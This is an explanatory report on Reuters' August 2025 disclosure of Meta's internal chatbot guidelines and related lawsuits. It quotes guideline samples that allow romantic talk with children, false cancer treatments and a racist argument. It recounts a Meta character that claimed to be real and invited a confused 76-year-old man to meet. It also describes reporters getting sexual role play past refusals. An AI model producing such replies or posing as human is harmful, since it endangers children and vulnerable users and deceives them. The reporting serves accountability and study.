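# Reuters' August 2025 Report on Meta's Internal Chatbot Rules for Conversations with Children

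## What did Reuters report about Meta's chatbot rules in August 2025?

On 14 August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported that Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had internal rules that let its chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The rules were in a document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (the Standards), which Meta's staff and contractors used when building and training the company's generative AI products. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, but said that the passages on children were erroneous and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

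Jeff Horwitz, a technology reporter, wrote two Reuters articles that day, and the Pulitzer Prizes reproduce both in full. *Meta's AI Rules Have Let Bots Hold Sensual Chats with Kids* described the document and how it treated subjects from medicine to violence. *Meta's Flirty AI Chatbot Invited a Retiree to New York* was about a man who died after setting out to meet one of Meta's chatbots. Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting for their coverage of Meta, which also dealt with scam advertising.

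### Meta's chatbots and the people who train them

The Standards applied to two kinds of product, both open to users aged 13 and over. The first is Meta AI, a general-purpose assistant that people use to ask questions or generate pictures, either in its own app or inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The second is AI characters, which are chatbots with personas. Meta made some of them, but users made most.

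Users created AI characters with AI Studio, a tool that Meta launched in the United States in July 2024. According to the launch announcement (Meta, 2024), anyone could choose a character's name, personality, tone, avatar and tagline, then keep it private, share it with friends or make it public. Instagram creators could also set up an AI version of themselves to answer messages from fans. In August 2026, Meta stopped people from creating or editing characters, but existing ones stayed active.

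Such chatbots run on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from a huge number of examples. According to Meta, most of the examples are unlabeled, but some come with human ratings or labels about safety. The ratings matter because raw text alone does not teach a model which of several plausible replies its makers want. People have to judge the replies, and they need written instructions to do so consistently.

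*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier generation of its models, describes the basic procedure. Annotators compared two replies and chose the one they preferred. They followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb might help the person who asked for them and still be unsafe. The annotators' choices then trained a reward model, a second program that learns human preferences and can apply them automatically to new replies, so guidelines followed by a limited number of annotators can shape replies that no annotator sees.

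The next generation of models, which powered AI Studio at its launch, kept much of this procedure. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred one reply, on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and sometimes edited the winning reply to improve it. The researchers trained on pairs with a clear winner and discarded pairs with similar replies. Meta disclosed less about Llama 4, released in 2025. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers document such work, found only a vague reference in the model's documentation to combining human-generated data from vendors with synthetic data.

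Many of the people who do this work are contractors. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*, a week before the Reuters articles, that Meta hired contractors through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier to review people's conversations with its chatbots. Four of them told Business Insider that users often disclosed their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Because contractors work outside the company, they depend heavily on its written guidance. Reuters reported that staff and contractors used the Standards to decide which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable, but no public source specifies exactly where in the training process contractors applied the document.

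### How the Standards worked

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the Standards, as had the company's chief ethicist. The Standards combined general rules with worked examples. A typical entry gave a sample user prompt, one reply marked acceptable, one marked unacceptable and a short explanation of the difference. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* reproduced several of these pairs. Comparing two similar replies helped a rater see where the boundary lay more precisely than an abstract rule could.

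Under the Standards, "acceptable" outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In an interview on the day of publication, transcribed in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz said that an acceptable reply might be unfortunate, but Meta would not change the model to prevent it ("we're not going to mess with the model").

Given this caveat, the acceptable examples should not be read as scripts that Meta wanted its chatbots to follow, because a rater comparing two acceptable replies could still prefer the more sensible one. But the Standards gave raters no grounds for reporting an acceptable reply as a fault, and a model that isn't corrected for a type of reply can keep producing it. Horwitz stressed that this was "an operational document" that Meta used to train its model, not a loose draft of possible future guidelines.

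### Medicine, race, public figures and violence

The rules on children drew most of the public attention, but they were only part of the document. Reuters also quoted or described rules on several other subjects, which give a better idea of how Meta's staff decided what to allow in general.

The rules allowed Meta's chatbots to give false medical information. In one example, a chatbot could tell a user that the usual treatment for stage 4 colon cancer was to prod the patient's stomach with quartz crystals that supposedly heal. The accompanying note called this obviously incorrect but permitted it because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Meta AI could not encourage users to break the law or give definitive medical, legal or financial advice with wording such as "I recommend". Judging by the passages Reuters quoted, a chatbot could therefore misstate how doctors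 treat cancer but could not explicitly recommend a treatment. Each chat began with a general warning that the information might be inaccurate.

Reuters reported that the rules also let Meta AI create false content if a disclaimer accompanied it. For example, the assistant could write an article alleging that a living British royal had chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, if it explicitly said the claim was untrue. This rule seems hard to reconcile with the cancer example, for which Reuters mentioned no disclaimer beyond the general warning. Meta's lawyers may have worried more about false claims that name a person, since these can lead to defamation suits, but the company gave no explanation and declined to comment on the royal example.

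The Standards prohibited Meta AI from using hate speech but made an exception for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", a legal term for traits such as race. In the sample prompt, a user asked for a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people". The reply marked acceptable asserted this, cited differences in average IQ scores and ended with "That's a fact". It included no counterargument and no sign that the model was only writing what the user had requested.

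The Standards prohibited dehumanizing language. Mediaite's *Meta Updates AI After Bombshell Report Reveals ‘Sensual’ Chats with Kids* printed the unacceptable version, which repeats the acceptable reply word for word and adds one sentence calling Black people "brainless monkeys". A contractor who applied the rule as written would have allowed the racist argument as long as it left out the insult.

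The Standards set stricter rules for images of public figures, and adding a disclaimer did not make a prohibited image acceptable. Meta AI had to reject requests for the singer Taylor Swift "completely naked" and "with enormous breasts". For a third request, in which Swift would be topless and cover her breasts with her hands, the Standards suggested that the assistant deflect the user by generating a picture of Swift holding an enormous fish. The document showed such a picture beside the topless image that the user presumably wanted, which was labeled "unacceptable".

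The rules for violent images depended mainly on how much injury the picture showed. For the prompt "kids fighting", Meta AI could produce an image of a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic image of one small girl impaling another. For "Hurting an old man", it could show punches and kicks but not death or gore. If a user asked for a man disemboweling a woman, the Standards let Meta AI supply a milder image instead of refusing. It could show a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, as long as he was not attacking her with it.

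These examples raise the question of what a company may produce itself, as opposed to what it lets others post. Older rules for social media did not have to settle this. Horwitz observed in the interview with Hendrix that a user could probably post fan art of Swift that Meta AI was not allowed to generate, so Meta held its own system to a stricter rule on that subject. The race example is harder to defend on the same principle. Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would let its bots generate some of this material. Douek argued that producing troubling content is different from hosting a user's "morally, ethically and technically", even though the law had not yet settled who is responsible for content a bot produces.

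Meta had no comment on the examples about race, Swift or violence. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had not revised the other passages Reuters had raised with it. At the time of publication, the rules still allowed false information and romantic role play with adults.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Horwitz's companion article was about an adult and an AI character created by Meta rather than by a user in AI Studio. The adult, Thongbue Wongbandue, was a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey. A stroke in 2017 had left him unable to work, and by early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

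He had been exchanging messages with "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger. Meta had introduced the original Billie in the autumn of 2023 as a supportive older sister with the face of Kendall Jenner, a model and television personality. Billie was one of 28 new AI characters, many of them tied to celebrities. Meta deleted the characters' social media personas in less than a year but kept a variant of Billie with the same opening line and a different woman's picture.

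The conversation ran to about a thousand words. Wongbandue wrote, often in garbled sentences, that he had had a stroke, was confused and liked Billie. According to Reuters, he never asked for romantic role play or proposed physical intimacy. The chatbot's messages still became flirtatious. It professed feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and suggested that they meet. When he repeatedly asked for assurance that Billie was real, it replied "I'm REAL", and it later gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

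Meta displayed a notice at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but the first few replies pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. The profile picture had a blue check mark beside it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic.

On the evening of 25 March 2025, Wongbandue set off with a suitcase to catch a train to New York, despite his family's efforts to keep him at home. He fell near a parking lot on a Rutgers University campus in New Brunswick and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people.

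The Standards are linked to his death by an omission. Reuters found nothing in them that restricted bots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users in person, so a rater who saw such messages would have had no specific rule against them to cite in marking them unacceptable. This does not show that the document caused the death. Reuters did not report that anyone at Meta had reviewed the conversation, and Horwitz acknowledged to Hendrix that a good deal of bad luck was involved.

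Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tried Big sis Billie and other Meta characters and found that they still routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the user firmly rebuffed them. They often suggested meeting without being prompted and said they were real. Billie invited the reporter on a date at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan.

In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX center concluded from the case that vulnerable users are not only children and may include anyone who is lonely. Lawmakers who concentrate on age checks could therefore leave many adults with little protection.

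### Dependence on Reuters' selection

The full text of the Standards has never been made public, and Meta would not give Reuters the revised version. Outsiders know the document only through the passages that Reuters quoted, displayed or described. There is no serious doubt that these passages are genuine, because Meta confirmed the document's authenticity and called the examples on children erroneous without denying that they had been in the document.

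The published examples may not be representative. Meta told Engadget that hundreds of examples, notes and annotations existed, but the press has published only about a dozen, and reporters naturally pick the striking ones. Readers cannot check whether a nearby page qualified a quoted rule, or confirm for themselves that the document nowhere restricted bots from posing as human. The examples also don't show how often Meta's chatbots gave the replies that the rules tolerated.

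The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found it understandable that Meta kept the document confidential, but frustrating because such guidelines are among the best available descriptions of how an AI system can be expected to behave. Published papers on Meta's models explain how raters record their preferences, but the Standards showed the specific replies those raters were supposed to allow.

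## How did the internal rules on children compare with the rules Meta had published?

Meta's published rules on children were stricter than the Standards. They covered innuendo and "inappropriate interactions" as well as explicit sex, while the Standards allowed romance and compliments about a child's looks but not sexual descriptions. But Meta had written the published rules mainly for people who post on its platforms or create chatbots, and it is unclear how far they applied to what Meta's own model said to a child.

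### What the Standards allowed and prohibited

The broadest rule allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another let them "describe a child in terms that evidence their attractiveness", according to the Reuters articles reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes.

The document illustrated both rules with sample conversations. In one, a user who claimed to be eight years old mentioned taking off their shirt and asked what the chatbot thought of them. The reply marked acceptable praised the child's body without mentioning sex. TechCrunch's *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* gave the prompt for another sample, a romantic role play in which the user addressed the chatbot as a lover and mentioned still being in high school. The acceptable reply described kissing and physical closeness. Both users indicated in their prompts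 that they were young, so the chatbot could not have mistaken them for adults.

Two rules limited these conversations. Chatbots could not "describe sexual actions to a child when roleplaying", as quoted in eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. They also could not describe a child under 13 "in terms that indicate they are sexually desirable". The distinctions were fine. A chatbot could profess love to a child but could not suggest that their love would develop further that night, according to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, an Ars Technica article reposted by aggregoctt.

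Raters therefore had to distinguish romance from sex, and attractiveness from sexual desirability. Judging by the samples, they were mostly looking for explicit wording. One reply listed as acceptable seemed to imply that a sexual encounter was about to begin but did not describe one.

### The age limit of 13

The rule against describing children as sexually desirable covered only children under 13, who were too young to use Meta's AI products. Reuters quoted no equivalent rule for users aged 13 to 17, the only minors Meta officially allowed.

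The omission may have been deliberate. The high school example suggests that the drafters used "child" to include teenagers. If so, they may have added "under 13 years old" only where they wanted a narrower rule. A chatbot could then have told a 14-year-old that they were sexually desirable, as long as it described no sexual actions. But this is an inference. Reuters did not report a sample reply of that kind, and an unpublished page may have contained a separate rule for teenagers. The ban on describing sexual actions had no age limit in the wording eWeek quoted, so it presumably protected teenagers too.

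### The Community Standards

Meta's Community Standards, its rules on what people may post or do on its platforms, include a section titled *Child sexual exploitation, abuse, nudity*. The version online in March 2026, which may differ from the one in force in August 2025, prohibited "content, activity, or interactions" that depict, praise or support the sexual exploitation of children, among other things. Its definition of children included "real minors, toddlers, or babies" as well as fictional characters and AI-generated content with a human likeness. It had separate headings for "inappropriate interactions with children" and "sexualization of children".

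Meta had prohibited some suggestive but non-explicit material years before the Reuters report. The Star's *Facebook adds new tools to fight online child exploitation* (2021) reported that the company would remove accounts dedicated to sharing images of children alongside "innuendo or inappropriate signs of affection" in captions, hashtags or comments. Meta's *Online child protection*, online in 2024, also prohibited sharing innocent images of children with inappropriate captions. Schneider's *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (2025) recorded a stricter rule dated 18 July 2025, about four weeks before the Reuters report, that let Meta disable an account for liking or saving prohibited content.

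It is less clear whether these rules applied to a chatbot. According to a 2026 version of Meta's *Policies*, the Community Standards apply to everyone and to all types of content, "including AI-generated content". Read literally, this covers a message from Meta's own model. But the enforcement process is designed for messages written by people. Meta can remove a post, notify the person who posted it and disable their account, but none of this would stop a model from giving the same reply to another child. Meta would have to change the model or filter its replies to prevent that.

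The comparison is also harder for WhatsApp, where people could talk to Meta AI, because Meta's *Community Standards* page lists Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads as the services covered, but not WhatsApp. Meta's *Safety policies* covers WhatsApp separately, as a private messaging service that differs from public social media.

### The AI Studio policies and the Meta AI terms

The AI Studio policies applied to users who made AI characters. According to Meta's statements, the main prohibitions included creating characters with "overly sexual attributes" or characters that impersonated someone without permission. Characters also could not present themselves as under 18, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta's response on Brazil's demand to remove AI chatbots*.

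These rules mostly cover what kind of character a user may design. Stone, the Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the company also had "clear policies on what kind of responses AI characters can offer", which suggests some of its rules covered replies too. His statement did not mention Meta AI, which the Standards also covered.

Meta's AI terms of service are a separate agreement with the people who use its AI products. Meta's *Other policies* lists "AI Disclosures" that apply to AI features on WhatsApp, Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Terms of Service*, a digest of changes to companies' terms, described a later revision in which Meta added prohibitions on social scoring and predictive policing to its acceptable use policy. An acceptable use policy restricts what users do with the AI, so it offers little protection to a child who receives a harmful reply without misusing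 it.

The table compares the Standards with the published rules, including those known from Meta's statements.

| Chatbot behaviour | The Standards | Published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sensual conversation with a child | Acceptable | Ban on "inappropriate interactions with children" |
| Remarks on a child's attractiveness | Acceptable | Ban on inappropriate captions and comments on images of children |
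| Sexual actions in role play with a child | Unacceptable | Ban on sexualized role play between adults and minors |
| Describing a child as sexually desirable | Unacceptable for children under 13; unclear for teenagers | Ban on sexualizing children, with minors included in the definition |
| Posing as a person under 18 | No rule reported | Ban under the AI Studio policies |

### A contradiction or a narrow interpretation?

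Meta accepted that the examples conflicted with its rules, calling them "inconsistent with our policies". A user who commented on a photograph of an eight-year-old in the terms the Standards allowed would probably have violated the older rules on images of children, even though the comment contained no explicit sex. Horwitz similarly told Hendrix in an interview that if a human user talked to a child in this way on Meta's platforms, there would be "no doubt that's not allowed".

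Alternatively, the drafters may have believed they were applying the published ban but interpreted it narrowly. The limits in the Standards correspond fairly closely to the two things Stone said Meta prohibited. The rule on sexual desirability resembles a ban on content that sexualizes children, and the rule on sexual actions resembles a ban on sexualized role play. If the drafters took "sexualize" to mean explicit sexual description, they could have treated anything milder as acceptable.

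The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts, had earlier recommended that Meta define "graphic depiction and sexualization" in its child exploitation rules and make clear that not all explicit language falls under those terms. It made the recommendation when it overturned the removal of a post, in a case that depended partly on how Meta treated reporting about rape and sexual exploitation. The Board was concerned that a vague rule led Meta to remove too much. With chatbots, a vague rule could instead allow too much, because a rater might assume that a reply without explicit language could not sexualize a child.

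A narrow interpretation of "sexualize" plausibly explains the rules on role play, where the drafters at least tried to separate romance from sex. It is less convincing for the sample involving the eight-year-old. To accept that sample, a rater had to conclude that admiring a partly undressed child's body did not present the child as sexually desirable, which is hard to defend even under the narrow interpretation. The two explanations could both be true, since the drafters may have tried to apply the ban and ended up contradicting it.

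### How Meta described its ban

Meta's descriptions of the ban varied, and some of the differences affect which conversations it covered. Stone told TechCrunch that Meta's policies "do not allow provocative behavior with children". That wording is broad enough to cover the romantic samples, but it does not specify whether teenagers count as children. Meta was more specific in its statement to Reuters, saying the policies prohibited "content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors". Awesome Capital (2025) reposted a New York Post article in which Meta described the ban in nearly the same terms.

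The phrase "between adults and minors" fits two human users, but a chatbot is neither an adult nor a minor. If the phrase is read as referring to the chatbot's persona, it would cover a 15-year-old talking to a character presented as an adult, but might not cover one talking to a character that posed as a classmate. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers a character with no stated age, or Meta AI, which has no persona unless a user asks for one.

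Later in August 2025, Brazil's government demanded that Meta remove chatbots that simulated sexual conversations in childlike language. Meta's reply, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published without a date, used different wording. It said Meta's policies prohibited "sexual role play involving under 18 users". This wording depends only on the user's age, not on what the chatbot is or pretends to be. The reply also referred readers to the AI Studio policies and the Community Standards section on child exploitation, which suggests that Meta considered that section relevant to chatbots.

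The two statements alone don't show that Meta had changed its rules, since a press officer may have described the same policy more carefully the second time. The new wording mentioned sexual role play but not romantic role play, which the Standards had expressly allowed. TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025) reported later guidelines that prohibited romantic role play with minors, and Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) refers to "inappropriate interactions with teens".

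### Hosting speech and producing it

The scope is uncertain partly because Meta developed its public rules for other people's speech. Douek distinguishes hosting content from producing it. Meta's responsibility for a sexual message that a user sends to a child depends largely on how well Meta detects and removes such messages. If Meta's chatbot sends the message, Meta has trained the model that wrote it and, under the Standards, may have told raters to accept it.

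Horwitz told Hendrix that a company cannot use "We're just a platform" as a defense when its own chatbot generated the content. But he also said that a conversation with a chatbot might be a private matter between the user and the bot. Hendrix added that some civil society groups regard chatbot outputs as partly the expression of the people who create and use them, and argue that restricting those outputs may affect users' right to receive information.

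Those arguments are stronger for adults than for children. They might explain why a company would let an adult write romantic fiction with a chatbot that it would not want in a public post, but not why a chatbot should have more freedom than an adult stranger to flirt with a child. Meta had also shown that it could set a stricter rule for its own system, as it did with sexualized pictures of Taylor Swift, yet the Standards' rules on children were looser than its published ones.

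### Enforcement in AI Studio before the report

Meta promised "policies and protections" when it launched AI Studio. According to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), a character went into a review queue if its maker wanted to share it with close friends or with everyone. Meta notified the maker when the character went live, and referred makers of rejected characters to its policies page. This review did not apply to characters set to "Only Me", because they did not have to be published.

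The review took place before other people started talking to a character. It could catch an obviously sexual name or description, but not the model's replies, which it wrote later in response to users. The people who made characters could not monitor the conversations either, because Meta did not let them see other people's messages.

In *Meta's new AI chatbots are already getting weird — and horny*, a Business Insider article from launch week, Bradley counted six "boyfriends" and four "girlfriends" after a day of testing. Most of the chatbots deflected requests for explicit sex, though one vampire character went further than the others. A Meta spokesperson responded that the company did not permit characters "with overly sexual attributes". Meta removed a character that claimed to be the YouTuber MrBeast after Bradley pointed it out, but the article reported no similar action against the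 romantic ones. Meta apparently did not consider a character "overly sexual" just for being a girlfriend, even though the features were open to 13-year-olds.

In March 2025, Ella Irwin, Meta's head of generative AI safety, said at a conference that there had been an "overcorrection" in AI safety guardrails. A month later, the Wall Street Journal published tests in which Meta's chatbots talked about sex with accounts registered to children. According to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*, one chatbot used the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena in a graphic sexual scenario with a user who identified as a 14-year-old girl. The Standards prohibited describing sexual actions to a child in role play. If that rule was already in force, the chatbot broke even Meta's more permissive internal rules.

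The Journal also reported, citing people familiar with the decision, that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed for looser restrictions, including exempting romantic role play from the ban on explicit content. Meta called the Journal's way of using the chatbots "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but said it had taken more steps to make such conversations harder to produce.

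A few days after the Journal's article, 404 Media tried to open AI Studio on Instagram from several accounts registered to minors and got an error message each time. It still opened from adult accounts. Meta did not immediately respond to questions about the block.

Stone acknowledged to Reuters in August that Meta had inconsistently enforced its ban on such conversations with minors. Reuters also noted that Fast Company had found sexually suggestive chatbots resembling children on Meta's platforms, despite the rule against characters that present as under 18.

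### What teenagers could still use in August 2025

The block did not cover Meta AI, which teenagers could still use. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, an undated assessment by a nonprofit that advises parents on media, warned that teenagers could reach the assistant through Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook without a separate download. It added that parents could neither monitor nor block the conversations.

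Teenagers could probably use many AI characters as well. 404 Media tested the page where people create and discover characters, but creators could also share them through links, direct messages, Instagram stories and their profiles. Meta had also made characters available on Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. 404 Media did not report whether these other routes still worked for minors.

Later evidence suggests that at least some did. PC Gamer's *Meta implements new rules for its AI after disturbing child safety report* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying in late August that the company was "limiting teen access to a select group of AI characters for now". Meta would have had little need to announce this if the spring block had already shut teenagers out of all but a few characters. It did not say how many characters teenagers could use before then.

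## Was the guidance an error, as Meta said?

The passages on children were probably not a drafting mistake. They formed a consistent set of rules, at least one sample came with a written reason, and the document recorded approval from several departments. It is harder to tell whether Meta's senior policy staff meant to allow such conversations. Internal messages from early 2024 suggest the company was planning romantic chatbots for teenagers, but no public document shows who wrote the passages or why one sample involved an eight-year-old.

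### What Meta conceded

Stone called the examples about children "erroneous" and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and said they had already been removed. Horwitz reported that Stone also said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. Stone admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

Most of Meta's explanation is easy to accept. Journalists' tests had already shown weak enforcement, and the passages were looser than the published bans. Horwitz told Hendrix it was "definitively true" that the language authorizing the conversations was gone. But Meta removed the general permission as well as the examples, so the problem went beyond a few badly chosen illustrations of a sound rule.

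The word "erroneous" could mean that someone made a drafting mistake, that someone wrote the rule on purpose but senior policy staff never meant to authorize it, or that Meta chose the rule deliberately and later regretted it. Stone's statement fits all three, and Reuters reported no explanation from him of how the passages got into the document or how long they had been there.

Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. In a letter to Meta, Senator Edward Markey's office cited the late revision as evidence that the company "fundamentally has no regard for child safety". The timing alone proves little, because an unnoticed error would also have remained until an outsider pointed it out. It counts against Meta mainly because the company had earlier reasons to check its rules. The Wall Street Journal sent Meta transcripts of sexual role play in February 2025 and published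 its findings in April. The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) then published a letter to Meta, dated 27 May, that cited the Journal's article.

### Evidence against a drafting slip

The sample involving the eight-year-old doesn't look like a slip, such as a missing "not" or a reply put in the wrong column. The document listed the reply as acceptable and, beside it, gave the reason that describing a child's attractiveness was acceptable. If someone had put the reply in the wrong column, the reason should have contradicted that placement.

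The other passages also suggest that the guidance was deliberate. The document stated a general permission, illustrated it and then set limits, and whoever wrote those limits must have thought about what was still allowed.

The document was also used for training, so people other than its drafters presumably read at least some of these pages. No public source reveals whether any of them objected.

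The recorded approvals make it unlikely that the document was an unofficial draft, but they don't prove that a lawyer or the chief ethicist looked at the sample with the eight-year-old and accepted it. The document is the only public evidence of the approvals, and Reuters did not report what each person had read. Someone asked to approve more than 200 pages with hundreds of examples may have read a summary, or only the pages on their own subject.

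### Did senior staff mean to authorize it?

According to Horwitz, Meta's position was that its "higher ups in policy" had never really intended to authorize the conversations. This is more plausible than a drafting slip, because the author could have written the passages carefully and the approvers could have missed them. Meta's published bans offer some support, since a policy executive who knew of them would have had good reason to reject the passages. An internal note later quoted by the Journal also offers some support. In it, an employee warned that within a few prompts the AI would "violate its rules" even with a user who said they were 13. Staff therefore believed that some rules protected young teenagers, although it is unclear from the quoted part of the note whether those rules covered romance or only explicit sex.

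If this explanation is right, the error was in Meta's review process. The departments that were supposed to catch such a rule approved it, and the company then trained its models with it. Meta has not named anyone who wrote the passages or read them before approval, so its account is impossible to confirm and hard to disprove.

A change Meta made to its products in spring 2025 is evidence against its claim that the guidance was an error. After the Journal shared its test results, Meta created a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing. The Standards set nearly the same limit for role play with a minor. Meta was responding to questions about sexual conversations with children, so the people responsible were presumably thinking about what to allow, and they appear to have treated romance with teenagers as acceptable. However, the Journal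 did not report who chose the limit, and it may have been just what Meta's engineers could put in place quickly.

### What management wanted

Much of the evidence for a deliberate choice comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). After learning of employees' concerns, its reporters held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots over several months.

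According to the Journal's sources, Meta at first set strict limits on racy conversation, in keeping with its all-ages, advertiser-friendly business. In a competition at the 2023 Defcon hacker conference, participants tried to make different companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was much harder to provoke than its rivals, but also more boring. Product managers told their staff that Zuckerberg was unhappy with so much caution. Meta then loosened the limits and created the exemption for romantic role play.

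Staff warned that the exemption would give adults access to sexualized underage characters and underage users access to chatbots that would engage in fantasy sex, but Meta went ahead. In autumn 2024, Zuckerberg questioned why the chatbots needed such strict guardrails and complained, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this".

The Journal also reported that safety staff wanted to stop AI characters from impersonating minors and to keep underage users away from chatbots capable of sexual role play. Zuckerberg initially vetoed a proposal to restrict "companionship" chatbots to older teenagers. After more senior executives joined the lobbying in late 2024, he agreed to bar accounts registered to teenagers from using characters made by users. Those accounts could still use Meta AI, which was capable of sexual role play.

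A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. Meta called the Journal's testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people used the chatbots, but Fortune (2025) observed that it did not deny the behaviour. Meta AI did often refuse or change the subject, and reporters got around this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. But the Journal also found that Meta AI engaged in sexual scenarios with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, including when the user began by giving their age and school grade.

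In Reuters' August 2025 article on Wongbandue's death, two people said Zuckerberg had scolded product managers at meetings in 2024 for rolling out digital companions too cautiously. They said he was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment. Other current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Reuters that the Standards reflected the company's emphasis on increasing engagement.

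That last statement is the most direct public link between management's aims and the document. But it is an interpretation by unnamed employees, and Reuters did not report that Zuckerberg had read the Standards or asked for the passages on children. The Reuters and Journal accounts are also not fully independent. Horwitz wrote the Journal's article before he moved to Reuters, and he told Hendrix that his work on chatbots and children had "spanned two employers", so some of the sources may be the same.

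### The messages from New Mexico's lawsuit

Written evidence from inside Meta became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit that was not originally about chatbots. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that Facebook and Instagram exposed children to sexual exploitation and other harms. Meta argued that chatbot records were irrelevant and that producing them before trial was "entirely infeasible". Torrez won access to the records at a hearing on 7 November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

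The court made the state's filing public on 26 January 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quoted from it the next day. The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to set reasonable guardrails. This was the attorney general's argument about the documents, and the messages themselves are more mixed.

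In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not consider it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults a product that would create romantic AI characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors". Their objection concerned adults talking to childlike characters, whereas the Standards raised the problem of chatbots flirting with children.

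In an email that Reuters quoted without a date, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for"? He also predicted a backlash. So at least one very senior policy executive knew that Meta might be heading towards sexual chatbots for teenagers, and thought it unwise.

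The filing included no messages or memos that Zuckerberg wrote, so his views appear only secondhand. In February 2024, an employee whose name was blacked out said that Zuckerberg supported barring chatbots from sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and barring adults from interacting with under-18 characters "for romance purposes".

According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the policy to be "less restrictive than proposed" and the company to present it in terms of "choice and non-censorship". He also wanted to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". The last point applied only to adults, so the summary does not show that he approved sexual conversations with children.

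Two employees discussed the plans again in March 2024. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI team's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. The two employees also mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would make available to users under 18.

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He argued that even the selected messages showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users, and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. This is a fair reading of the February message, but Meta did not consistently apply the second limit. More than a year later, the Journal found that adults could still engage in romantic role play with characters that described themselves as high school students.

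The first limit, a ban on explicit conversations with younger teenagers, also does not rule out romance with them, or necessarily explicit conversations with older ones. The Standards made a similar distinction. Together with the March messages, this makes it hard to believe that romance between chatbots and teenagers was only an oversight, since people at Meta had discussed it and some had objected while others were building it.

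None of the messages Reuters quoted concerned the drafting or approval of the Standards, so they can't show that the plans for "Romance AI chatbots" led to the rule. They also don't explain why the Standards included a sample with an eight-year-old, who was too young to have an account. A deliberate choice therefore explains the passages on teenagers better than it explains that sample. A drafter may have applied a permission meant for teenagers to all children, and the approvers may have missed it, but this is speculation.

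### The trial and the August 2026 ruling

The New Mexico case went to trial a week after the messages became public. The jury phase ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of the state's First Judicial District Court. The jurors had to decide whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, by misrepresenting its platforms or failing to disclose their risks. In opening statements, a lawyer for the state said Meta knew internally that young people's safety was not its priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*.

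The jury found against Meta. To count the violations, it had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico would not have used the platforms if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. It arrived at 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Fortune (2026) described New Mexico as the first state to win at trial against a major technology company for endangering children.

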